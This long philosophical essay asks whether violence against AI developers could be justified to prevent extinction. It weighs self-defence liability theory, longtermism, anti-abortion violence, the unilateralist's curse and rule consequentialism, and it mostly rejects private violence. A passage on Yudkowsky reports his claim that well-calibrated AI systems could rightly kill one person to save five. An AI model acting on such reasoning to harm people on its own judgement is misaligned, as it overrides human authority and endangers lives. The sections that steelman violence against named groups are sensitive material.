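Longtermists think that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Because their estimates of the stakes are among the largest in philosophy, critics often ask whether they would permit atrocities. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill first argue that the best options available today are mostly those that are best for the far future. It does not follow that people *ought* to choose them, because a deontologist can think that choosing the best option is sometimes forbidden or not required.

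They connect the two with a "stakes-sensitivity argument":

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They mainly have in mind decisions about where to give money and which career to follow. Their argument covers only cases in which no serious side-constraint applies. Killing someone would breach such a constraint, so the argument neither supports an attack nor rules one out.

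In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill consider whether longtermism justifies the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy. They think it doesn't, for two reasons. Constraints against acts this serious are much more plausibly absolute, or nearly so, than minor constraints. And in almost all cases, some other option would do about as much long-term good without violating the constraint. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Elsewhere in the paper, they imagine medieval longtermists who spread Christianity by violence because they thought it would benefit the future.

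The footnote is in tension with Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion, where they write that a plausible deontology must become more consequentialist in its verdicts as the stakes rise. If so, they need to explain why this doesn't extend to killing. *In defense of stakes-sensitivity* calls their principle extremely modest and points out that moderate deontologists let even the most serious constraints give way. Greaves and MacAskill have shown that longtermism is compatible with a near-absolute ban on killing, but they have not derived the ban from it.

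Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step because they refuse to add up small benefits to many people. An attack that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 8,000 would improve each person's chance of survival by about an eightieth of a percentage point, while its victim would lose everything. These philosophers compare people one at a time, so they would side with the victim. Karri Heikkinen argues that such views conflict with the stakes principle and that longtermists should argue against them directly instead of trying to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can have a duty to vote or cut their emissions even though each person who benefits gains very little. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

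Two popular books by longtermists state limits on harmful means more plainly. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warns that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake. He tells readers never to give in to this, because one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work, especially Ord's, does not face the same problems.

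Only some of these limits follow from longtermism itself. Ord's warning about damage to the cause follows from longtermist goals if he is right about the effects of misconduct, and so does MacAskill's point about calculations. Both are practical reasons, and they would lose force if violence worked and did not damage the cause. MacAskill's further claim, that harm may be wrong even when it has the best results, would still hold, but it comes from deontology. Longtermism is a view about how much the future matters, and on its own it does not say what people may do to protect it. A longtermist who is also a strict consequentialist therefore has only the practical reasons, as does a threshold deontologist once the threshold has been passed.

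## Self-defence against people who create a risk to everyone

Most deontologists who forbid killing the innocent still allow killing in self-defence or in defence of others. If the people who build dangerous AI count as attackers, using force against them would not sacrifice anyone innocent. Someone defending violence would then not have to show that extinction is a supreme emergency or that preventing it overrides the rule against killing the innocent. This is the most serious non-consequentialist argument for violence because almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts the permission it starts from.

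The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts self-defence with choosing the lesser evil. An engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one may be justified, but the one person keeps the right to life, so the good has to be much greater than the harm. A would-be murderer, however, has no complaint if the victim fights back, and may not resist in turn. Philosophers call this liability to defensive harm, meaning that the murderer has lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others.

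In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes being liable to be killed from deserving to die. If people deserve to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody has to die. Liability gives no such reason, so an argument from liability cannot support punishing AI developers or taking revenge on them.

### The conditions of defensive force

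Defensive force traditionally has to meet five conditions:

- The target must be liable.
- The force must be necessary. A victim who can stop an attacker by breaking his arm may not kill him.
- The force must be proportionate. A woman may not turn a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, even if nothing else would prevent the slap. Harm to bystanders has to meet a much stricter standard than harm to the attacker.
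- The threat must be imminent.
- The force must have a reasonable prospect of success.

Philosophers widely accept necessity and proportionality as requirements, though they argue about the details. Imminence is more contested. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015), the political philosopher Jason Brennan imagines a kidnapper who plans to murder a captive in six days. A rescuer may kill the kidnapper today if that is the only way to free the captive. Imminence may therefore matter mainly because people who face a distant threat usually have time to find an alternative to killing.

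Some philosophers also reject the condition about success. Daniel Statman describes a man surrounded by a gang. He can shoot one or two of them but will almost certainly die anyway. Many people think he is permitted to shoot, and Statman explains that he is defending his honour even though he cannot save his life. That might excuse hopeless resistance, but it doesn't help anyone who argues that violence would prevent extinction.

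McMahan and Helen Frowe disagree about whether an attacker can be liable to more harm than is needed to avert the threat. Suppose a gunman chases a man to the edge of a cliff, unaware that the man has a parachute and could jump to safety. McMahan thinks a person is liable only to the least harmful means of averting the threat, so the gunman is not liable to be shot. Frowe thinks the gunman is liable, because shooting him would stop the threat and would be proportionate, although it would still be wrong to shoot him when the man could jump. They agree that a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose is not liable to defensive killing, because killing the poisoner cannot save the victim. On both theories, then, a developer whose death would not reduce the danger keeps the right to life.

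### The conscientious driver

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people lose their right to life when they will otherwise violate someone else's, even if they are not acting. On her view, if a villain pushes a man off a cliff and the man is about to crush you, you may kill the falling man. Critics object that, by this reasoning, a falling stone would also violate rights. Others hold that only blameworthy people are liable to be killed in self-defence.

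McMahan takes a position in between. He thinks people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and their action is not justified given all the facts. His main example is a driver who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. One day a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing it up with the driver inside. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to drive knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. Since one of them must now die, McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver should bear the consequences of his own choice.

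McMahan contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. The man could not have foreseen any danger in making a call, so he isn't liable. McMahan also thinks liability comes in degrees. If the pedestrian could save herself by accepting a minor injury, she might have to accept it and spare the blameless driver.

Many philosophers find the verdict on the driver too harsh. Seth Lazar notes that the pedestrian also chose to walk near traffic, and asks why the two shouldn't toss a coin. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving benefits society enough that nobody has a right to have others refrain from it, so the driver keeps his right to life. McMahan concedes that the difference between driver and pedestrian matters only slightly, morally, and that most people's intuitions about the case are weak.

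### Researchers who believe they are reducing the danger

Some AI researchers sincerely believe that their work makes extinction less likely, for instance because a careful company will be ahead of a careless one. The closest case in McMahan's paper is an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident. McMahan doubts that the driver's good purpose removes liability, because he sees no principled place to draw the line between the ambulance driver, someone taking a sick dog to the vet, and a philosopher on the way to give a paper about defensive killing.

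If he is right, a researcher's liability depends on what the research does, even if their intentions are good. Someone whose work lowers the risk poses no threat, and killing them would put everyone in more danger. But a researcher who speeds up the development of a system that will kill everyone resembles the ambulance driver, and could be liable without being to blame. The benefits they hoped for would not justify the result. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, concludes that even legitimate aims such as medical research could never justify bringing about extinction.

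Other theories are more lenient. If only blameworthy people are liable, a researcher with reasonable beliefs is not liable, and it is hard to call a belief unreasonable when many experts share it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accuses the founders of AI companies of "groundless optimism", but scientists such as LeCun are optimistic too. Quong thinks people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights, and a researcher who believes a system is safe does not do that. David Clark objected in 2026 that people can also become liable by being mistaken about whether they are endangering anyone.

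A theory strict enough to make well-meaning researchers liable also makes well-meaning attackers liable if they are wrong about the threat. McMahan describes a frightened resident who reasonably mistakes a harmless stranger for the stranger's twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. On McMahan's account, the stranger may kill the resident in self-defence.

### Uncertain threats and shared work

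In McMahan's example, a conscientious driver loses control of his car and it veers towards another motorist. Both took the same risk by driving that day, but only the driver who has lost control is liable. McMahan concludes that imposing a risk does not make people liable unless they also pose an actual threat. By this reasoning, AI developers are liable only if their systems really are going to kill people, and nobody knows whether they are. If the risk of extinction were 10%, someone who killed a developer would have a 90% chance of killing a person who was never going to cause extinction.

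A defender of violence could answer with the case of a prisoner facing five riflemen, only one of whom has real bullets. None of them knows which. The prisoner can escape by killing any one of them, because the others will run away. Most people think he may do this, although there is only a one in five chance that the rifleman he kills could have hurt him. So a threat doesn't always have to be certain to justify killing. But unlike the riflemen, AI developers are not trying to kill anyone, and experts disagree about whether they are creating a risk of extinction at all, whereas the prisoner knows the odds. Most philosophical work on self-defence is about cases where the facts are settled, so it gives limited guidance here.

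Thousands of people contribute to an AI system, but making only a small contribution to a threat does not always exempt someone from defensive force. If 110 people each accepted $20 to pour a litre of water into a bath so that a murderer could drown his victim in it, and a hundred litres were enough, no single helper would make a difference. Yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. However, McMahan and Cécile Fabre think that civilians generally contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to killing. If tiny contributions were enough, investors, chip makers and paying customers might also be liable for the threat from AI, which is hard to believe.

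A more serious problem for the argument is that engineers can be replaced. Killing one of the helpers lets the victim escape, but killing one engineer leaves colleagues and rival companies to carry on the work. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes this point by noting how widely AI development is distributed. If the work continues, the killing does not avert the threat, and the engineer is no more liable to be killed than the poisoner is.

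### Political means and bystanders

The claim that violence is necessary also fails while people can campaign, go to court and vote. Yudkowsky notes that hundreds of computer scientists, Nobel laureates and others have signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be taken as seriously as nuclear war. He thinks what they already accept is enough to motivate policy.

A less violent option can make killing unnecessary even if it isn't certain to work, though its chances matter. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, killing him probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him may not be necessary. Anyone using this reasoning to justify violence against an AI company would need evidence that violence was much more likely than politics to prevent extinction, and there is no such evidence.

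An attack could also hurt cleaners, guards and neighbours who have no part in building AI. Since they are not liable to be harmed, harming them could be justified only as the lesser evil. Saving everyone on Earth would be a large enough benefit, but only if the attack had a real chance of achieving it.

It may also matter whether the people an attacker claims to defend want to be defended. Jonathan Parry argues that the benefit to people who validly refuse rescue cannot help to justify harming bystanders. Suppose a killer is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and the only way to stop him would also kill a bystander. If saving five lives would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not, a single refusal rules out the rescue. Many people would refuse an attacker's protection from AI, and on Parry's view their survival could not count towards justifying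 the attack. Critics reply that a few people should not be able to veto the defence of many.

Several facts would have to change together for self-defence to justify violence against AI developers. Most theories of self-defence would permit force against someone about to release an engineered plague that will certainly kill everyone, if the police cannot arrive in time and stopping that person would end the danger. AI development is different because the threat is disputed, the work doesn't depend on any one person, and governments have time to act. Stronger evidence of danger would resolve only the dispute about the threat. It would also make lawful action easier to achieve, which would weaken the case for private violence.

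### The parallel with anti-abortion killings

Opponents of abortion have faced the same question for decades. Paul Hill, who was convicted of killing a doctor and the doctor's security guard in Florida, argued that people may defend an unborn child with any force they could use for a born one. In 1994, a magazine asked other opponents of abortion to respond. The responses, published as *Killing Abortionists* by Alvare, Arkes and colleagues, mostly rejected the killings while still holding that abortion kills a human being. Richard Land argued that private citizens must not intend to kill and that democratic reform was still possible. Bernard Nathanson would have allowed lethal force against a doctor who was beginning an abortion, but thought Hill had taken it upon himself to dispense justice. Frederica Mathewes-Green said that someone else would take the dead doctor's place. Hadley Arkes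 thought Hill's act was not morally equivalent to the doctor's, but feared that saying so would encourage more killings.

In *On Anti-Abortion Violence*, Williams (2021) argues that such replies are inadequate. He imagines lightly guarded camps that each kill hundreds or thousands of unwanted children a year, in a country where every peaceful appeal has failed. Hardly anyone would forbid a violent rescue. If a foetus has the same moral status as a child, he argues, it is hard to deny that some violence against abortion providers could be justified too. A rule against acting while political channels are formally open would also forbid rescuing the children. A ban on premeditated force would forbid a trapped woman from killing a husband who she knows will eventually murder her. To the objection that other doctors would replace those attacked, he answers that the supply of doctors is not endless.

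Williams does not endorse the violence. He treats its wrongness as almost certain and concludes that the premise about the foetus must be mistaken. In a 2015 poll he cites, 3% of Americans said violence to prevent abortions is ever justifiable, while 89% said it is not. Firm moral convictions can count as evidence about the status of a foetus because that is a moral question, whereas whether AI is dangerous is a factual question.

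Other philosophers argue that the premise does not justify violence. In *How Not to Defend the Unborn* (2021), Hershenov and Reed argue that abortion resembles letting someone die who needs your help to live, and that it is wrong to kill people who kill only to avoid giving such help. Even if this is right, it does not cover AI developers, who would be creating a new danger. Verdict's *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (2015) distinguishes a passer-by who happens upon a murder from a person who travels to a place where killing is routine. That distinction would apply to someone who travels to an AI company to commit violence, but it seems weak, because it would also count against people who set out to liberate a death camp.

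Brennan does not think early abortion is murder. But in his post for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he writes that if it were as bad as murdering adults, and no peaceful means worked, there would be a strong presumption in favour of defensive violence. He thinks people should argue about the status of the foetus and whether violence is necessary.

Abortion providers and AI developers both do legal work that they usually think is right, and their opponents still have political options. For someone who believes that each abortion kills a person, preventing one saves a life even if thousands of others go ahead. But stopping one AI company saves nobody from extinction if another builds the same system. The objection that someone else will do the work is therefore much stronger against attacks on AI developers than against attacks on abortion providers.

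### Whether legal permission gives protection

Brennan's theory of resistance to injustice suggests that a company cannot answer the argument from self-defence just by pointing out that the law allows its work. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he describes police officers beating a man they have already subdued, and argues that a witness may use force against them on the same terms as against a criminal gang. He calls this the moral parity thesis and rejects the opposing idea that officials have special immunity. If a government's own officers lose their protection when they commit a grave injustice, a company with the government's permission presumably does too.

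That removes one objection to violence, but the conditions that were missing are still unmet. Brennan defends force only when it stops an immediate injustice and peaceful means would not work as well. He writes that violence is "rarely a good way to fix a systematic problem". His argument would not cover an attack meant to slow an industry or frighten its regulators. A sympathetic review in The Philosophers' Magazine, *When All Else Fails*, stresses that he does not claim defensive action against officials is often justified.

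In a review of Brennan's book *When All Else Fails*, the law professor Simone Sepe says he thinks even this is too permissive in a democracy. Suppose an officer is using force on a suspect. One witness thinks the officer is committing an injustice and attacks him, and a second witness thinks the first is the aggressor and attacks her. Shared respect for legitimate authority prevents this escalation, and Sepe warns that relying on everyone's private judgement would bring it back. In response to the general worry that people will make mistakes, Brennan says they are far more likely to obey when they should resist than to resist when they should obey.

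His reply is more convincing for a beating that witnesses can see than for a disputed forecast. Someone who believed that delaying AI would delay new medicines, and that millions of people would die as a result, could attack safety campaigners and claim to be defending patients. Someone who attacked an AI company to prevent extinction would be using the same argument, and neither could point to anything that a witness could check.

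## The case against violence from its consequences

People who judge actions only by their results cannot object to an attack on the ground that it violates someone's rights. People in the AI-risk communities usually reply that such people should refuse violence anyway, because it would not prevent extinction and would probably make it more likely. Other arguments give anyone who calculates that violence would help reasons to distrust the calculation.

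### Replaceable people and companies

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that the AI industry would survive the loss of any one person or company. If the head of a leading laboratory decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the laboratory down, the owners would appoint someone else. If the owners gave up, their researchers would take jobs at other companies. No single researcher knows how to build superhuman AI, either. If one of them died by chance, someone else would make a different discovery towards it a few months later.

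Yudkowsky thinks that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5% because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Closing one coal-fired power station, by contrast, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air even if every other station stays open. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

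One commenter thought this comparison would not persuade anyone tempted by violence. Such a person believes the target is helping to cause the danger, so a closer comparison would be bombing nuclear power stations to end cancer. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten everyone else in the industry. The target's being replaceable does not rule this out, since a replacement could be frightened too.

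A third commenter pointed out that "violence does not help at all" is a different claim from "violence has a lower expected value than peaceful action", and thought the essay relied too much on the first. Yudkowsky concedes that losing some research would gain a little time, and the break-even point is so low that a little might be enough. To refute the expected-value argument, its opponents therefore need to show that an attack would do harm, not just that it would achieve almost nothing.

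The same goes for the claim that delay is enough. One commenter defended local political campaigns because they might buy time. The reply was that some local efforts build the coalition needed for global action, whereas violence makes that coalition harder to build.

### How an attack could raise the risk

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways violence could backfire. Executives who feared for their lives might speed up AI development, hoping that technological superiority would protect them. Companies might cancel outside audits and treat employees who raised concerns as security threats. In a crisis, they would also tend to promote people comfortable with secrecy and confrontation, while cautious researchers stayed away from a field the public associated with terrorism.

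Governments might hand AI policy to defence agencies, which would make decisions in secret. Politicians would cancel meetings with safety advocates, and payment processors and web hosts might drop advocacy groups. The post also predicts that China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement linked to violence. That could end the chance of an agreement between China and the United States, which may be the only reliable way to prevent extinction.

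There is some evidence of guilt by association. After the attack on Altman's home, Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI were facing questions, although both groups reject violence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, described people who responded by demanding that others stop promoting the idea that AI could end humanity, and one person who wanted an end to "non-expert activism". These reactions fall far short of the permanent stigma that the post predicts after a single attack. The claim that frightened executives would speed up is a guess about their psychology.

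Yudkowsky also points to supporters of faster AI development who taunt people who fear extinction for not being violent. He infers that these supporters expect violence to help their own side, because they would be afraid to provoke it if they thought it would stop AI. The taunts are weak evidence of that, since people also taunt opponents to make them look like hypocrites. A commenter noted that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

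One reader who objected to *Rejecting Violence* asked why it assumed that attackers would target researchers rather than infrastructure. *You can't trust violence*, another LessWrong post, accepts that violence against property differs importantly from violence against people. But attacks on property could lead to a crackdown even if nobody died, and because AI companies share computing services with hospitals and emergency services, damaging equipment could also kill people.

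The same reader noted that small terrorist groups often have advantages over large states. But a group can evade the police for years without changing what a state does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that if governments treat AI as a military priority, using force to stop them would mean defeating the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote in a legislature.

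The reader's last objection is that any violence would probably come from a separate faction, and that militant environmentalists do not seem to have done much damage to the mainstream climate movement. This objection is harder to answer because whether extremists hurt moderates is an empirical question, and the post contains no data on it.

Another reader complained that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to come forward and correct the post's mistakes. Its author agreed, and said he had asked two AI models for criticism. One of their suggestions was to include the strongest argument for violence, but he left it out because he feared that people would quote it out of context. So the post gives only one side. It does show several plausible ways an attack could increase the risk, and a calculation that leaves them out is incomplete.

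### Counting both directions

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and an 80% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 8 billion people alive, a change of 0.01 percentage points changes the expected number of deaths by 800,000. The chance of success therefore reduces expected deaths by 160,000 and the chance of failure increases them by 640,000, for a net increase of 480,000, not counting anyone killed in the attack itself.

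In general, if q is the probability that the act helps, b is the amount by which it might lower the risk, r is the amount by which it might raise it, and N is the number of lives at stake, then

Expected lives saved = (q × b − (1 − q) × r) × N.

N multiplies everything in the brackets, so raising the stakes makes a gain or loss larger but doesn't turn one into the other. The table keeps b and r at 0.01 percentage points and compares people alive today with Bostrom's cautious estimate of future lives.

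| Chance that the act lowers the risk | Result for 8 billion lives | Result for 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480,000 lost | 600 billion lost |
| 50% | No change | No change |
| 60% | 160,000 saved | 200 billion saved |

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the same point in words, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Large stakes do make it more important to get q right and to compare the possible harm with the possible benefit. An act that could raise the risk by four times as much as it could lower it would need more than an 80% chance of helping.

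*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that things can always get worse, even if people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed may feel they have nothing left to lose. If the risk of extinction rose from 98% to 99%, expected deaths would rise by 80 million and humanity's chance of survival would halve. The post adds that violence might also raise the chance of outcomes worse than extinction, in which vast numbers of people suffer.

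This reply depends on the value of q, which nobody can measure. The table gives the opposite answer if q is 60% instead of 20%. The case against violence therefore needs some reason to distrust the people who arrive at the higher figure.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people who act alone will do harmful things too often. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. It took only one person to import the rabbits, no matter how many others thought it a bad idea.

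Suppose that an act would do more harm than good, and that N people could each carry it out. If each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, and acts on that judgement, the probability that at least one of them does it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of mistakenly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 63%. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Even if people's estimates of the benefit of acting are right on average, the highest estimate is usually too high, and the person who holds it is the one who acts.

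The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, but people who read the same forums may make the same ones. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance that anyone makes a mistake would fall to 5%, but all 20 would make it together. Real communities are somewhere between these two cases.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person in this position should ask how good the act would be if everyone else who could do it had judged it harmful. In one version of their model, where a typical error in estimating the act's value is 1 unit, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, the estimate should be above 0.54, and if four could, it should be above 1. They propose that people who cannot do such calculations defer to the law or to a majority vote, even an imaginary one. People can keep their own opinion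 as long as they do not act on it alone.

Someone considering an attack on an AI company can hardly discuss it openly. But they can see that many people share their fears, that almost none of these people have attacked anyone, and that the best-known people who share those fears condemn violence. They should conclude that they are probably overestimating the value of the attack.

The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in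 which case the curse would have helped correct this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, defends acting alone more generally.

Their reply allows for whistleblowing but hardly for attacks. The unilateralist's curse is worse when an act is irreversible, as killing is. A wider vote would also have to include the many people who do not believe that AI threatens them.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies. If 20 laboratories each decide for themselves whether a powerful system is safe to build, the most optimistic one will build it. That is a good argument for rules that bind every laboratory, but it does not support attacking one, because the attacker would also be acting on a private estimate.

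### Distrusting one's own judgement

The unilateralist's curse would arise even if everyone's errors were random, but in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people's errors about violence and power are systematic. He thinks humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for the group. In his example, a young revolutionary running on this "corrupted hardware" truly intends to replace a corrupt regime, then enjoys power much as the people he overthrew did.

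If this is right, the feeling that a murder would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky's solution is the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately avoids limiting the rule to cases where murder only *seems* to benefit the tribe, because a person affected by the bias would answer that in this case it really would.

Philosophers often describe cases in which killing one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human could be that certain, but he calls this a dodge and thinks people should face such questions. He concludes that a society of well-calibrated AI systems with no tendency to be corrupted by power could rightly kill one to save five, but that humans should keep to the prohibition on killing. He still regards this as consequentialism, because the reason to follow the rule is that people who abandon it get awful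 results.

In the comments, a reader asked what happens when the stakes become enormous. Another answered that this makes it even more important not to rely on a feeling that "this will work". A third said that Yudkowsky had put too much weight on human corruption and too little on how unpredictable the results of any act are, a problem an AI would also face.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument about self-deception fits coups better than lone attacks, because a revolutionary may end up with power, whereas someone who attacks an AI company is more likely to end up in prison. An attacker who wants revenge or a feeling of importance could still be self-deceived, but the evolutionary argument does not establish that. People can also deceive themselves into doing nothing because it is safer. Yudkowsky recognises that the right rule depends on the direction of the bias, and says that creatures who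 overestimated the harm of benefiting themselves would need the opposite rule. The case for a special rule against violence therefore depends on whether people are more prone to invent reasons for killing than for holding back. Yudkowsky mentions historical statistics in support of such rules but does not give any.

### Rule consequentialism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* explains that consequentialists who tell people to follow such rules disagree about what the rules are for. Act consequentialists treat a rule against killing only as a guide. On their view, a murder that happened to have the best results was right, even though the murderer should not have trusted the calculation that favored it.

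Rule consequentialists think the murder was wrong. In their view, an act is wrong when it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it.

Critics of rule consequentialism object that the best code of rules would have an exception for every case in which breaking a rule does more good, so it would require the same acts as act consequentialism. Rule consequentialists reply that a code has to be simple enough to teach, and that exceptions tempt people to misuse them and make everyone else feel less safe. "Do not kill unless it would save humanity" is short, but anyone with a frightening enough theory could use it to justify killing. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its opponents, on the theory that AI will cure diseases and anyone who delays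 it is a murderer.

But rule consequentialists do not want people to follow a rule when doing so would lead to catastrophe. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the theory, includes a rule that people must prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, explains that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule in question. Preventing one death justifies breaking a promise, but not cutting off somebody's legs. Woollard thinks the boundary is vague and that this is a strength of the theory, since people would find it very hard to learn a code that drew a sharp moral line between saving n people and saving n − 1.

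Extinction would surely be bad enough to count as a disaster whichever rule was at stake, even the rule against killing, so rule consequentialism does not prohibit killing absolutely. If killing one person were plainly the only way to save everybody, the rule to prevent disaster would probably require it.

The disaster rule does not justify an attack by someone who merely believes it might work. Rule consequentialists calculate expected value from justified probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes "crazy estimates". A moral code that let people act on their own forecasts of disaster would also have terrible results once millions had learned it. The disaster rule is most plausible in emergencies that other people can recognise, where there is good evidence that breaking the ordinary rule would help.

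### If violence worked

Each of these arguments depends on facts that could change. The argument from replaceability would be weaker if one project were years ahead of the others, and the argument from backfire would be weaker if governments responded to attacks by making concessions. Some philosophers reject rule consequentialism for this reason. They think the rule against attacking innocent people is necessarily justified, whatever human nature is like.

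Critics of the AI-risk communities ask more bluntly whether those who call violence ineffective would support it if it worked. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* recalled that when somebody put this to Yudkowsky, he denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay. The commenter was still uneasy, because long arguments that terrorism would fail can alarm people who expect to hear simply that it is wrong. Those people cannot tell what such a clever arguer might decide next. The commenter suggested that people most need to be able to trust each other when the world is in danger, but was not confident that ordinary morality applies in every extreme case.

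Mowshowitz answers the critics by writing that violence is ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective". People spend more time on whether it works because almost everyone already agrees that it is immoral. Arguing that violence would fail is also practical, because someone seriously considering an attack may already have decided that ordinary morality no longer applies, but might still listen to that argument.

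This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but not every consequentialist can give it. An act consequentialist cannot say that an attack would be wrong even if it had the best results overall. They can say only that nobody should trust a prediction that it would. That argument protects well against confident amateurs, since the curse and self-deception would remain even if the industry became easier to disrupt. It would protect less well if there were strong, public evidence that violence worked.

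A rule consequentialist can go further and condemn even an attack that turned out well, because one lucky result does not change which rules are best for everyone to accept. But the rule against violence would weaken if violence regularly prevented disasters that nothing else could prevent, so only an absolutist can promise to reject killing regardless of the evidence.

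## The view that only states acting under law may use force

Yudkowsky rejects private violence but wants governments to be ready to use force against anyone who builds a superhuman AI. A worldwide ban has to deal with countries that refuse to join. Philosophers argued about the same problem in the 1940s, when the danger was nuclear war.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

Until 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that once the Soviet Union had them too, an arms race would end in a war of annihilation, and he thought only a world government could prevent it. He wanted Western countries to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. In a December 1947 speech, he imagined the alliance telling the Russians, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with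 you". He thought they would probably give in. If they didn't, he said, the world might survive the war, as long as it came soon.

Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found none that called for an immediate attack. Until the end of 1947, Russell supported war only if the Soviet Union rejected an ultimatum, and he expected the Soviets to accept. He became less confident in 1948. In a private letter that May, he endorsed the ultimatum again but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins considers the letter morally close to calling for war outright.

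Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. Perkins thinks Russell used "preventive war" in two senses and also wanted to draw attention away from the letter.

Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell did not, because he proposed threatening war in order to prevent it. Perkins replied in *Russell and Preventive War* that this makes Russell's policy sound too mild. Russell was willing to carry out the threat, and he said in 1959 that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have their bluff called.

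Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, denies that Russell's optimism excuses him. He argues that a serial killer who resolves to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress is no less wicked for thinking that he probably won't meet one. Lackey adds that the threat would have worked only if Stalin had believed it, which would probably have required Truman to commit irrevocably to war. Perkins answers that people's expectations affect how much blame they deserve, even if they don't affect whether the policy is right.

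The serial killer is an imperfect comparison, since he isn't threatening anyone to prevent a greater number of deaths. But Lackey also raises a more serious problem, which is that Russell knew very little about how the Soviet Union would react. Supporters of an AI treaty who expect that nobody will ever have to enforce it by war also need evidence for that.

Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he would have invited the Soviet Union to join and gone ahead without it if it refused. That plan was reasonable for a mutual defence alliance, but it would not work for a ban on superhuman AI, because a single country outside the ban could still build a system that killed everyone.

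### Bostrom on pre-emptive action

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories would soon build their own, and sooner or later somebody would use one to release self-replicating robots that destroyed the biosphere. Until there was a reliable defence, governments would have to restrict the machines everywhere. They would first try to persuade reluctant countries to join, but if persuasion failed, they would have to use force or the threat of force.

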